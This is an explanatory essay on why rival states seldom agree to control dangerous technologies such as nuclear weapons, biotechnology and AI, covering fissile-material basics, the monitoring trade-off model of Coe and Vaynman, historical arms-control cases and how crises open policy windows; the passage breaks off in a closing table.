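# When states cooperate to control dangerous technologies, and what crises have to do with it

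## The technologies, the kinds of agreement and the question

A catastrophic-risk technology is one that could cause mass death or comparable harm across borders through misuse, accident or loss of control. Nuclear weapons are the oldest clear example. Engineered pathogens are another, and many researchers now include advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Because the harm would cross borders, governments have a reason to control these technologies together. Even rivals occasionally do so, though far more often they do not.

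The most striking case of rivals cooperating began in 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up and left nuclear weapons in several new states. Under the Nunn-Lugar law, named after two US senators, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons that its main adversary had built for use against it. This is known as cooperative threat reduction, in which one state pays for, or helps with, securing or destroying another state's weapons and materials. Russian officials let American and British specialists into some of Russia's most sensitive defence sites. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that collects declassified documents, describes fierce resistance to this inside the Russian ministries and calls the programme a "towering success". The archive is not impartial, since Senator Nunn and his foundation supported its research on the subject. Still,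 the Yugoslav-style breakup with nuclear weapons that officials feared in 1991 did not happen.

Rival states have nothing like this for most dangerous technologies. Arms control in general includes any agreement between states to limit, ban or disclose weapons. Even so, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call it "exceedingly rare historically". Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, counted about 225 such agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Her count is generous, since it includes terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

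There is even less evidence from outside the military field. Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology with the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND. He concluded that effective controls tend to focus on physical assets, which are much easier to govern than knowledge or code.

What made the arrangement of the 1990s possible, and how much of it was due to the crisis that came before it? The answer matters for AI as well as for nuclear history. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on an incident channel for AI, a line governments use to warn each other of a dangerous event. It is unclear whether deeper cooperation can follow without a disaster.

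### Fissile material and how little a bomb needs

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. The *Global Fissile Material Report 2022* (2022), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, explains the physics. When a neutron enters the nucleus of a fissile atom, the nucleus usually splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a certain amount, called the critical mass, the reaction sustains itself. A bomb suddenly pushes its material well past that point, and the number of neutrons can then double 80 times within a millionth of a second. Only about one kilogram of material split in each of the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

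This material does not occur naturally in usable form. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical and about one percent heavier. Enrichment separates the two by this small difference in weight, today mostly in gas centrifuges. Uranium counts as highly enriched if it contains at least 20 percent uranium-235, though weapons typically use 90 percent or more. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Engineers must then extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel by remote handling behind heavy shielding. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) rates separating plutonium as easier than enriching uranium, because it involves separating different elements rather than two forms of one element.

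IPFM calls the difficulty of producing fissile materials the main technical barrier to acquiring nuclear weapons. Security at storage sites matters so much because a state or group that steals or buys finished material skips the hardest part of the work.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, sets the official measure of how little material could be enough for a bomb. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material at which one cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into finished metal components.

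| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from oxide and other unirradiated compounds; 1–3 months from irradiated fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Uranium below 20 percent enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The times apply only if the state already has working facilities and has finished all the non-nuclear parts.

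The IAEA's significant quantity is more than the minimum a bomb requires, though people often confuse the two, as Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The figure allows for losses in manufacture, and inspectors use it to plan how often they visit. The Nagasaki bomb held 6 kg of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy works with 4 kg. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money and would need its member states to pay for the extra inspections, so the threshold is partly a budget decision.

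The world's stocks are enormous compared with these amounts. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts them at about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. The plutonium alone amounts to about 71,000 significant quantities. Less than 10 tonnes of the HEU is under international safeguards, because nearly all of it belongs to states with nuclear weapons. Safeguards would not stop a thief anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that guarding material against theft is a sovereign responsibility, and that the IAEA has no legal authority over how a state does it. So when a state cannot guard its own stock, other governments have no inspectorate to call on and have to make a deal with that state.

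### Kinds of cooperation, from shallow to deep

These agreements differ mainly in how much each government gives up, whether information, freedom of action, or control over who enters its territory. The order below is rough, and a state can accept a demanding agreement on one matter while refusing a less demanding one on another.

A hotline is the least demanding kind of agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up theirs in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The agreement limited no weapons and didn't require either side to reveal anything it preferred to keep secret. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the first link was a teleprinter that carried only text, not the red telephone of popular imagination. The two governments chose text because they wanted leaders to have time to read and think, and because they feared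 errors in rapid spoken translation.

A notification duty goes further, because a state that stays silent about an accident breaches the agreement. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the reactor accident at Chernobyl, and it entered into force within about a month. It covers accidents that may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations such as the World Health Organization.

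Safety conventions put mild pressure on how a state runs its own installations. Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, each party writes a report on its nuclear power plants, answers written questions from the others and defends the report at a review meeting. IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)* counts 98 parties and describes the review as non-coercive. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* notes that the convention has no verification provisions. The IAEA says the process has made plants safer, but it supports this by citing features of the process (self-assessment, shared practice, public trust) and does not compare safety before and after.

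In an export-control group, suppliers agree to restrict what they sell and to whom. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 participating governments, took shape after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which showed that technology supplied for peaceful purposes could be used in a weapons programme. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own licensing system. The burden falls largely on buyers outside the group, which may be part of the reason that rivals such as the United States, Russia and China can all belong to it.

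Nunn-Lugar is the model for assistance programmes, in which the recipient accepts foreign money and specialists at places it used to keep secret, and the donor's legislators have to justify spending public funds on a rival's arsenal. US legislators did so in 1991, during a recession.

The deepest agreements are verified limits and bans. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of land-based missiles and to admit each other's inspectors. The hardest part was deciding how much inspection to demand. Vaynman writes that verification topped the list of unsettled issues President Reagan's advisers brought him three months before the signing. Such agreements can also lapse. New START, the last treaty that capped US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.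 According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), this also ended the supply of official data the treaty had provided on those forces.

### Four types of crisis

A crisis is a sudden danger or breakdown that leaders believe they must respond to quickly. Crises over dangerous technologies fall into four types, depending on whether the harm has already happened and whether anyone intended it.

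A near miss is a catastrophe that almost happens. The standard example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. An accident does harm that nobody intended, as at Chernobyl. An attack is deliberate use of the technology by a state or a group, such as the sarin attack outside Damascus in August 2013, which killed large numbers of civilians. The last type of crisis is the collapse of the state that holds the technology. There may be no explosion and no victims, but the government that paid the guards and kept the records falls apart while the weapons remain. A collapse also lasts longer than the other types. The missile crisis was over in two weeks, but the danger from unguarded Soviet material went on for years, which gave governments time to set up a programme to deal with it.

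Some shocks don't fit the scheme well. India's 1974 nuclear test was deliberate and hurt nobody, but it revealed a gap in existing controls. The discovery after the 1991 Gulf War of how far Iraq's secret weapons programme had advanced also revealed a gap. Both shocks are closest to near misses, because governments learned of a danger before it caused harm.

### Why counting only the successes misleads

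In the examples so far, the Cuban missile crisis came before the hotline, Chernobyl before the notification convention, and the Indian nuclear test before the suppliers' group. Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* traces both parts of that group's guidelines to "a significant proliferation event". But these examples can't show how often crises lead to rules, because a list of existing rules leaves out the shocks that produced none. Anyone who starts from treaties and looks back for a crisis will also usually find one.

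Some invented numbers show the size of the error. Suppose there have been 40 crises and that a relevant agreement followed within five years of 8 of them. A historian who studies those 8 agreements finds a crisis behind every one. Yet the chance of an agreement after a crisis was only 8 in 40, or 20 percent. If 20 percent of calm five-year periods also brought an agreement, the crises made no difference whatever. The quantity of interest is a difference between two rates:

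effect of crisis = P(agreement | crisis) − P(agreement | no crisis)

Crises that led nowhere are needed for the first rate, and quiet periods, with and without agreements, for the second.

Coincidence can make crises appear to produce agreements. Vaynman's 225 agreements over three centuries average about one every year and a half, so some arms control agreement will follow soon after almost any disaster. An agreement is evidence of a link only if it involves the states that the crisis touched and addresses the danger that the crisis exposed. Secrecy can also make the link look stronger than it is, because a near miss that officials concealed, and that changed nothing, is unlikely to appear on anyone's list of crises.

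Failures are also easy to overlook because no event marks their date. Governments have discussed a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons since the 1990s. In 2000 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty called for its completion within five years. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty FMCT Fact Sheet* (2023), Pakistan, with Chinese backing, has blocked discussion in the responsible UN forum every year since. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) explains that Pakistan wants the talks to cover existing stocks as well because it has less material than India.

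Some agreements did not follow a disaster. Vaynman argues that arms control becomes more likely when domestic political change makes a rival harder to read. Her opening example is the INF Treaty. Moscow had new leaders, Washington had a weakened president, and each side was unsure whether its old picture of the other still held. She adds that agreements also occur in stable conditions. Her explanation partly covers the collapse of a state, which is an extreme political change, but it does little to explain cooperation after reactor accidents.

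A crisis may contribute less to an agreement than it seems to, even when the two are clearly linked. According to PNND, a network of legislators who work on nuclear disarmament, the idea and drafts for a Washington–Moscow hotline date from 1954. On that evidence, the missile crisis moved governments to adopt an existing proposal that had gone unused for eight years. Nobody can say whether they would otherwise have adopted it later, perhaps in 1965, or never.

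The Soviet case is harder to explain because the collapse brought several changes at once. Between 1989 and 1992, fear of unsecured weapons rose sharply, hostility between Washington and Moscow fell, a new leadership took over in Russia, and the Russian state ran out of money. Any of these could have led Russia to open its weapons sites.

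## Why rival states seldom agree to limit dangerous technology

States often spend heavily on weapons without gaining an advantage over their rivals. If two enemies each build a hundred missiles, the balance of power between them barely changes, and both would have been richer if they had agreed to build none. Coe and Vaynman put world military spending in 2016 at about $2.7 trillion, or 2.2 percent of global output. The usual explanation for why rivals don't make such agreements is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this can't be the whole story, because a state can prove its honesty by letting the other side's inspectors go wherever they like, yet even honest states refuse to do so.

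One explanation for why these agreements are rare is that inspectors learn more than they came to check. An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also sees its layout, its other weapons and their condition, all of which would help an attacker. This is called the monitoring trade-off, because inspection strong enough to detect cheating may also reveal secrets that endanger the inspected state.

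### How the theory works

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can try to arm in secret, and a second can respond by attacking or by arming too. Both can avoid arming and fighting through a deal in which the first state promises not to arm and the second makes concessions in return. Sometimes the second state can check the promise by itself, with satellites, spies and intercepted messages. An agreement that relies on these methods is a "closed deal". In an "open deal", the first state helps with the checking, usually by admitting inspectors.

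A closed deal is possible if cheating doesn't pay, which in the model means:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of trying. S is what the deal saves the two states together. G is what the new weapon would gain the cheater, compared with getting caught. The discount factor δ, which is below 1, makes later payoffs count for less. The left side is the loss a cheater risks, weighted by the chance that the other side finds out, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating. The more a new weapon would shift the balance of power, the better detection has to be. A ban on nuclear weapons therefore needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, since a few hidden bombs matter far more when the permitted number is zero.

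If satellites and spies can't reveal enough to deter cheating, a deal also needs inspectors. But their findings improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war, and if that state learns enough, it would rather exploit the information than keep its promises. The deal therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state is better off breaking it. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

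In the model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the other side could react. The states could then accept perfect inspection, so the monitoring state would learn of any cheating at once and be no worse off militarily than without a deal. On this theory, fear of cheating blocks an agreement only when the inspections needed to detect it would also reveal information that endangers the inspected state.

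The amount of inspection needed to detect cheating depends mainly on the weapon. Small items that factories can produce quickly, or that resemble civilian goods, need more intrusive checks. The amount of inspection a state can safely accept depends on what else inspectors would see, so it is lower in secretive states and at military sites. Coe and Vaynman illustrate both limits with nuclear weapons. A ban on producing fissile material requires visits to a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. A ban on turning the material into bombs would require access to many military bases, because the work is small in scale and can pass for ordinary explosives testing.

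### A numerical illustration

The numbers below are invented, and the setup is much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model. A state decides whether to accept a deal and, if it accepts, whether to cheat. Inspectors detect cheating with probability p.

| Outcome for the inspected state | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Complies with the deal | 2 |
| Cheats, undetected | 10 |
| Cheats, detected | −5 |
| No deal | −1 |

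Inspection also lowers the state's payoff by h × p, because more thorough inspectors learn more of its secrets. This loss is the same whether or not the state cheats, so it does not affect the choice between complying and cheating. Leaving it aside, cheating has an average payoff of 10(1 − p) − 5p, or 10 − 15p. Complying has a payoff of 2, so it is at least as good as cheating if 2 ≥ 10 − 15p, which means that p must be at least about 0.53.

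The state must also prefer the deal to no deal, so 2 − hp must be at least −1, which means p can be at most 3/h. If inspectors learn little of military value, and h = 4, the state accepts any p up to 0.75, and every level between 0.53 and 0.75 supports a deal. If h = 8, the state accepts at most 0.375, which is below the 0.53 needed to deter cheating, so no deal is possible. A deal becomes impossible once h rises above about 5.6. The deal fails in the second case because inspectors learn more of military value, even though nobody has become more aggressive or less honest.

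With h = 0, even a payoff of 1,000 for undetected cheating wouldn't prevent a deal. Deterrence would need p of about 0.993, but the state would have no reason to refuse the inspections this required. The illustration treats the harm from inspection as fixed. In the real model, that harm comes from the chance that the other side will use what it learns, so it depends on how hostile that side is.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

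Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three rivalries. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but couldn't get it on its own. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and most of its biological programme was discovered only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors.

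Saddam Hussein had reason to fear weapons inspections. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The Iraqi office in charge of concealing weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and he lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work. Almost all the visits that Iraq blocked involved sites tied to his security or his palaces, and captured recordings of his meetings show officials discussing the danger to the regime. Senior US officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

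The recordings are unusually good evidence of motive. Coe and Vaynman also argue that there would have been no war without the trade-off, which is much harder to establish. Their argument assumes that Washington would have settled for disarmament, although it had spent years trying to remove Saddam. Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so inspections would have had to be permanent.

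Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. The Washington and London naval treaties had no inspections, but shipyards took years to build a battleship, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". Air forces and armies could expand quickly, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and conscription gave a country trained men to call up. France insisted on inspections for any deal on these forces. Britain refused because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks had fallen, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France's security against Germany, and the French would have seen that the guarantee was worth little.

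Allied inspectors in defeated Germany struggled to tell civilian machinery from military, according to a history by Richard Shuster cited in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023). One firm made artillery under cover of railway work. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection could have worked, since the Allies had already imposed it on Germany, but that experience was less encouraging than they suggest. Arms control between the wars may have been difficult partly because no inspection that a sovereign state would tolerate could have detected enough.

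The Cold War rivals understood the trade-off from the beginning. In a 1951 estimate, which Coe and Vaynman found in the archives, the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would also expose more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles, with extensive inspections. Moscow refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept their own proposal. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) succeeded in 1972 without inspections because it limited silos and submarines rather than the missiles themselves, and satellites could by then count these launchers.

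Satellites alone could not verify compliance with the INF Treaty of 1987, because the missiles it covered were small and moved on trucks. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in America. Critics called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because in theory it would have let the Soviets inspect a cereal factory. The CIA advised giving up on inspections altogether.

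An X-ray sensor helped rescue the treaty. The Soviet Union made the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, in the same factory as the SS-25, which it would allow, and the two missiles had identical first stages. American experts devised a sensor for the factory gate that measured the second stage inside its closed canister and revealed little else. In the illustration's terms, the sensor lowered h without lowering p.

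*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) generalises from such devices. A sensor eases the trade-off only if the inspected state can confirm that it collects only what the two sides agreed. To allow this, the inspecting state may have to reveal how its equipment works, which it may also want to keep secret. Even small excesses can cause disputes. Russian complaints about the INF scanner concerned images only a few centimetres larger than the treaty allowed. Using a neutral inspectorate doesn't remove the problem either, as the CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq showed.

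Soviet leaders had also stopped believing that inspection was dangerous, so the sensor was only part of the change. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, General Akhromeyev objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political members outvoted him. Foreign Minister Shevardnadze later wrote that resistance to inspection had mostly been meant to hide weaknesses.

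Coe and Vaynman treat this as a discovery that the risk had been small all along. Yet they count the British Admiralty's fear as a real security concern, even though the Admiralty had also wanted to hide weakness. The Soviet divisions were in the same condition in 1986 as before, but the leadership minded less if Americans saw it. This makes the theory harder to test than it looks, because a researcher who already knows that leaders accepted inspections can always conclude that the trade-off must have been mild.

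The three rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures the size of these arms races, not the share of arming caused by the trade-off, since some of the spending would have gone ahead even with perfect inspection. The case studies, however, show officials in several countries, over seventy years, rejecting inspections for the reason the theory gives.

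### Why some technologies are harder to limit

Most military technology is dual-use, meaning it also has civilian uses. This explains little by itself about why states can't control a technology, though diplomats often give it as the reason. States have limited plenty of dual-use technologies, including ships and reactors. Vaynman and Volpe distinguish two properties that the term "dual-use" covers.

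Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. The researchers scored it by looking at a technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert a civilian version. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on its cost. Poor distinguishability means inspectors must look more closely to check compliance. States accept less inspection when integration is high, because inspectors would also see more of their unrelated activities.

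Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 weapons technologies as high or low on each property. They split those that changed over time into separate periods, which gave 29 cases. Then they compared the scores with the agreements states reached or failed to reach.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites | 16 cases, deals with little or no inspection: warships, aircraft, artillery |
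| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, deals that are narrow or closely inspected: nuclear technology, chemical weapons | 5 cases, almost no deals: cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953, satellites since 1970 |

They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" and expect AI to end up there. They left out components such as semiconductors, which would also have landed in the dead zone, because no state had seriously tried to limit them. Including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is, since the lack of a treaty would not have been evidence for it.

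Long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets over time. Early space rockets and nuclear missiles were the same machines. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a modified R-7 missile, less than two months after the R-7's first successful full-range test flight. The inspections in the American freeze proposal of 1964 therefore had to cover the space programme too. Both sides would have declared their rocket factories, announced every launch and let observers examine the rocket beforehand. By about 1970, armed forces kept their missiles in hardened silos or on mobile launchers, while space agencies launched bigger rockets from well-known open pads. Negotiators no longer had to worry that one could pass for the other, and SALT I followed.

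Coe and Vaynman explain SALT I differently, although Vaynman worked on both studies. They attribute it to better satellites, while the explanation here is that rockets had become easier to tell apart. A third possibility is that a freeze in 1964 would have locked in the Soviet Union's disadvantage in missiles, but by 1972 it had caught up. All three conditions changed in the same few years, so comparing the failure in 1964 with the success in 1972 can't show which mattered most.

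A laboratory that grows a pathogen to develop a vaccine uses much the same equipment and skills as one that grows it for a weapon. Civilian uses of biotechnology multiplied after scientists learned to modify living organisms genetically in 1973, and by 2000 regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs. Inspectors looking for weapons work would have to enter a huge number of sites, many of which hold trade secrets.

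The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but left out verification because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors. The Soviet Union then ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of the treaty. Later talks on adding inspections failed. American biotechnology companies opposed inspections, and according to a history of the Soviet programme that Coe and Vaynman cite, the US government also opposed them because it wanted to protect its own biodefence work.

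Vaynman and Volpe rate the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as only moderate support for their theory, since they predicted no treaty. They suggest that the United States signed because it saw little military value in biological weapons, had already decided to give up its own, and assumed that Moscow felt the same. The timing also counts against them, because they score civilian biotechnology as widely used from 1953 but date the boom to 1973, a year after governments had agreed to the treaty.

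Chemical weapons are a bigger difficulty for the theory. Chemical technology gets the same scores as modern biotechnology: its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and it is rare in armed forces but common in industry. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s has intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe explain that governments could persuade the chemical industry to accept them because it was mature, already heavily regulated and had fewer secrets left to protect. That is plausible, but the explanation comes from studying the negotiations and could not have been predicted from the scores. The two properties help identify what negotiators will find difficult, but they are less reliable for predicting whether a treaty will follow.

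### When leaders want a deal

Rival governments often don't want an agreement enough to try for one, even if they could check that it was being kept. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that rivals share an interest in avoiding the burdens of competition, but each also wants the best possible terms on everything else that divides them. Pursuing those terms can keep them from agreeing to limit the competition.

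A government that seems eager for arms control invites its rival to ask for something in exchange. Weisiger gives the example of the war in Ukraine, where American officials would not want to help Russia win in exchange for a nuclear agreement, while some Russian officials would prefer to hold arms control back as a bargaining chip. Even a hotline can become a bargaining tool, because the more Washington stresses how much it values one, the more China can signal resolve by not answering. Weisiger adds that leaders now give little weight to the harm that could come from having no agreement, because nothing since the Cuban missile crisis has made it vivid. A crisis can change that, though not always in favour of restraint. He argues from theory and recent events, without a systematic test.

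Domestic opposition is another common explanation for why rivals seldom agree. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how much inspection is enough, and that if inspection were harmless, a government could adopt whatever level satisfied its most suspicious faction. Their argument applies to opponents who fear cheating but not to those who object to the concessions themselves, and Weisiger expects that a significant group in Congress would object to concessions whatever the terms.

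*Enemies in Agreement* links arms control to political change inside a rival state, which may lead other governments to risk an agreement anyway. Vaynman calls this change domestic political volatility, a term that covers any significant change that raises the possibility of a new foreign policy, such as a new leader or mass unrest. It leaves other governments unsure how strong the rival's reasons to cheat are, and they are most uncertain when they think strong and weak reasons are equally likely.

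Uncertainty can lead to agreement in two ways. States that already cooperated informally start to worry that their cooperation may not last, so they write the arrangement down, with light monitoring. States that had expected each other to cheat start to think cooperation might work, so they risk an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring.

Another example with invented numbers shows why even governments willing to risk a deal need strong monitoring. Suppose a deal with an honest rival is worth 3 more than no deal. A deal with a cheat loses 2 if strong monitoring catches the cheating early, and 8 if monitoring is weak. A government that sees a 10 percent chance that its rival is honest expects to lose 1.5 even with strong monitoring, so it stays out. At 50 percent, it expects to gain 0.5 with strong monitoring and lose 2.5 with weak monitoring, so a deal is worth trying only if the monitoring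 is strong.

The argument fits the INF Treaty well and helps explain why Soviet leaders stopped fearing inspection in 1986. New leaders had less reason to protect the habits and reputation of the old military establishment. But volatility is far from sufficient, since leaders change and crowds protest often, and Vaynman counts only about 225 arms control agreements in three centuries. At most, political change makes an unlikely event somewhat more likely. It also doesn't reduce what inspectors would see, so a severe trade-off can still block a deal when both governments have decided to take the risk.

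### Agreements in tense times, and after cheating

This account may be too gloomy. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that rivals have reached agreements both when relations were tense, as with the INF Treaty, and when they were calmer, as with SALT I, and that agreements have survived cheating. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and it also violated SALT II. The United States still negotiated and signed the INF Treaty before the Soviet Union had corrected these violations. Other states did not rush to use chemical weapons after Syria did, or to build nuclear weapons after North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

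These cases show that states can reach agreements without good relations, but relations may still make a difference. Ruling that out would also require counting the tense years without a treaty. The INF talks suggest that timing matters, since the round held in the worst years of the early 1980s broke down, and agreement came only after Gorbachev had taken power and met Reagan twice. Coe and Vaynman's theory requires a level of inspection that both sides can accept, which even enemies sometimes find.

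Agreements that survive cheating are a more serious challenge to the formal model, in which a state that detects cheating stops cooperating. Real governments can also tolerate a breach that doesn't shift the military balance, or keep a flawed agreement because it still gives them information. Egel and Vaynman note that the United States used data from Open Skies, a treaty that allowed surveillance flights, to respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014, despite doubts about Russian compliance.

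Several of these examples are weaker than they appear. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, so it never came into force and is not an example of a treaty that survived. The United States left Open Skies and the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of violating them, so two of the agreements did eventually break down over alleged cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention outlasted the largest known violation of any such treaty, by the Soviet Union, but mainly because other governments had no good way of detecting it.

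## How a crisis changes what governments will accept

A crisis can make leaders see the lack of an agreement as dangerous, when it may have looked tolerable for years. Inspectors would still see the same secrets as they would have before the crisis.

Roughly, a shock draws attention, people argue over what it means, a few leaders gain the freedom to act, someone has a plan ready, and governments adopt it before attention moves on. The process can fail at any of these steps. Most of the theory comes from research on domestic politics, especially in the US Congress, and it applies less well to two rival governments.

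### From a shock to an agreement

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention to a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term in a 1984 book based on interviews about American health and transport policy. He applied it loosely to disasters, symbols that catch on, and policymakers' personal experiences. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, defines a potential focusing event more narrowly, as one that is rare, harms a particular community, and becomes known to leaders and the public at the same time. The last condition excludes many near misses with weapons, which officials can keep secret for decades.

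In normal times, specialists handle most issues, working on many at once, while top leaders deal with only a few at a time. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes how a "policy monopoly" can keep an area unchanged for long periods, because the same people control how the issue is defined and who gets a say in it. A focusing event, such as a crisis, can break the monopoly by forcing top leaders to deal with the issue themselves. In weapons policy, the specialists work mainly in defence ministries and intelligence services, which have the most to lose from foreign inspectors. Moving the decision to top leaders could therefore make a government much more willing to accept inspections.

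Some disasters lead to far more government action than others. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, television showed oil-covered wildlife to the whole country. Birkland concluded that public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 had less concrete results. Its effects were hard to see, but nuclear power was also a more polarised subject, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to visibility.

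Birkland accepts that his theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will draw. The theory can therefore help explain what happened after a disaster, but it can't predict which disaster will change policy. He looks for effects in the two years after an event.

People then argue over what the event means. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) observed that after a disaster some groups try to widen the issue and others try to contain it. He once assumed that a disaster mostly teaches people about the real problem behind it, but he now thinks that large events become symbols, and each side gives them the meaning that suits it. After the 2011 reactor accident at Fukushima in Japan, countries drew different conclusions about nuclear power. Between rivals, the most important disagreement is whether they face a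 common danger or one of them is to blame.

A crisis also lets a few people at the top overrule officials who could normally block a decision. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London policy institute Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), adds that this works only if others accept the authority of those at the top. Otherwise the response stalls or splits. This is harder between states, because no crisis gives anyone authority over both Washington and Moscow, so two leaders have to overrule their own sceptics at about the same time.

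Leaders who are ready to act still need a proposal to adopt. Kingdon described policymaking as three largely independent streams: problems, proposed solutions, and politics. A policy window is the limited period when all three come together and governments can adopt a previously blocked proposal. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that someone may have to prepare the solution in advance, because attention often moves elsewhere before anyone can work through the options from scratch. The Washington–Moscow hotline is an example, since proposals for a direct link were already circulating before the Cuban missile crisis.

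Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. A Commons Library guide for campaigners, based on Kingdon's book, lists several reasons: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal wins enough support. Birkland describes how opponents can also slow the process down until people's attention shifts from the disaster to the cost of the solution.

### The inspection example in a crisis

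In the earlier example with invented numbers, a crisis can make a deal possible without changing inspection. The state gets 2 − hp from a deal and −1 without one, where p is the chance that inspectors detect cheating and h is how much their findings can hurt the state. With h = 8, the state accepts a deal only if p is at most 0.375, which is below the 0.53 needed to deter cheating.

Suppose a crisis convinces the state's leaders that having no agreement is much more dangerous than they thought, and the payoff of no deal falls from −1 to −4. They now accept inspection as long as 2 − 8p is at least −4, so p can be as high as 0.75. Any value of p between 0.53 and 0.75 supports a deal.

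But the same crisis may also make the state more afraid of what its rival would do with the inspectors' findings. If h rises to 12, the highest p the state will accept is 6/12, or 0.5. That is higher than before the crisis but slightly lower than a deal requires, so a deal is again impossible.

| Situation | Payoff of no deal | h | Highest p the state accepts | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
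| Before the crisis | −1 | 8 | 0.375 | No |
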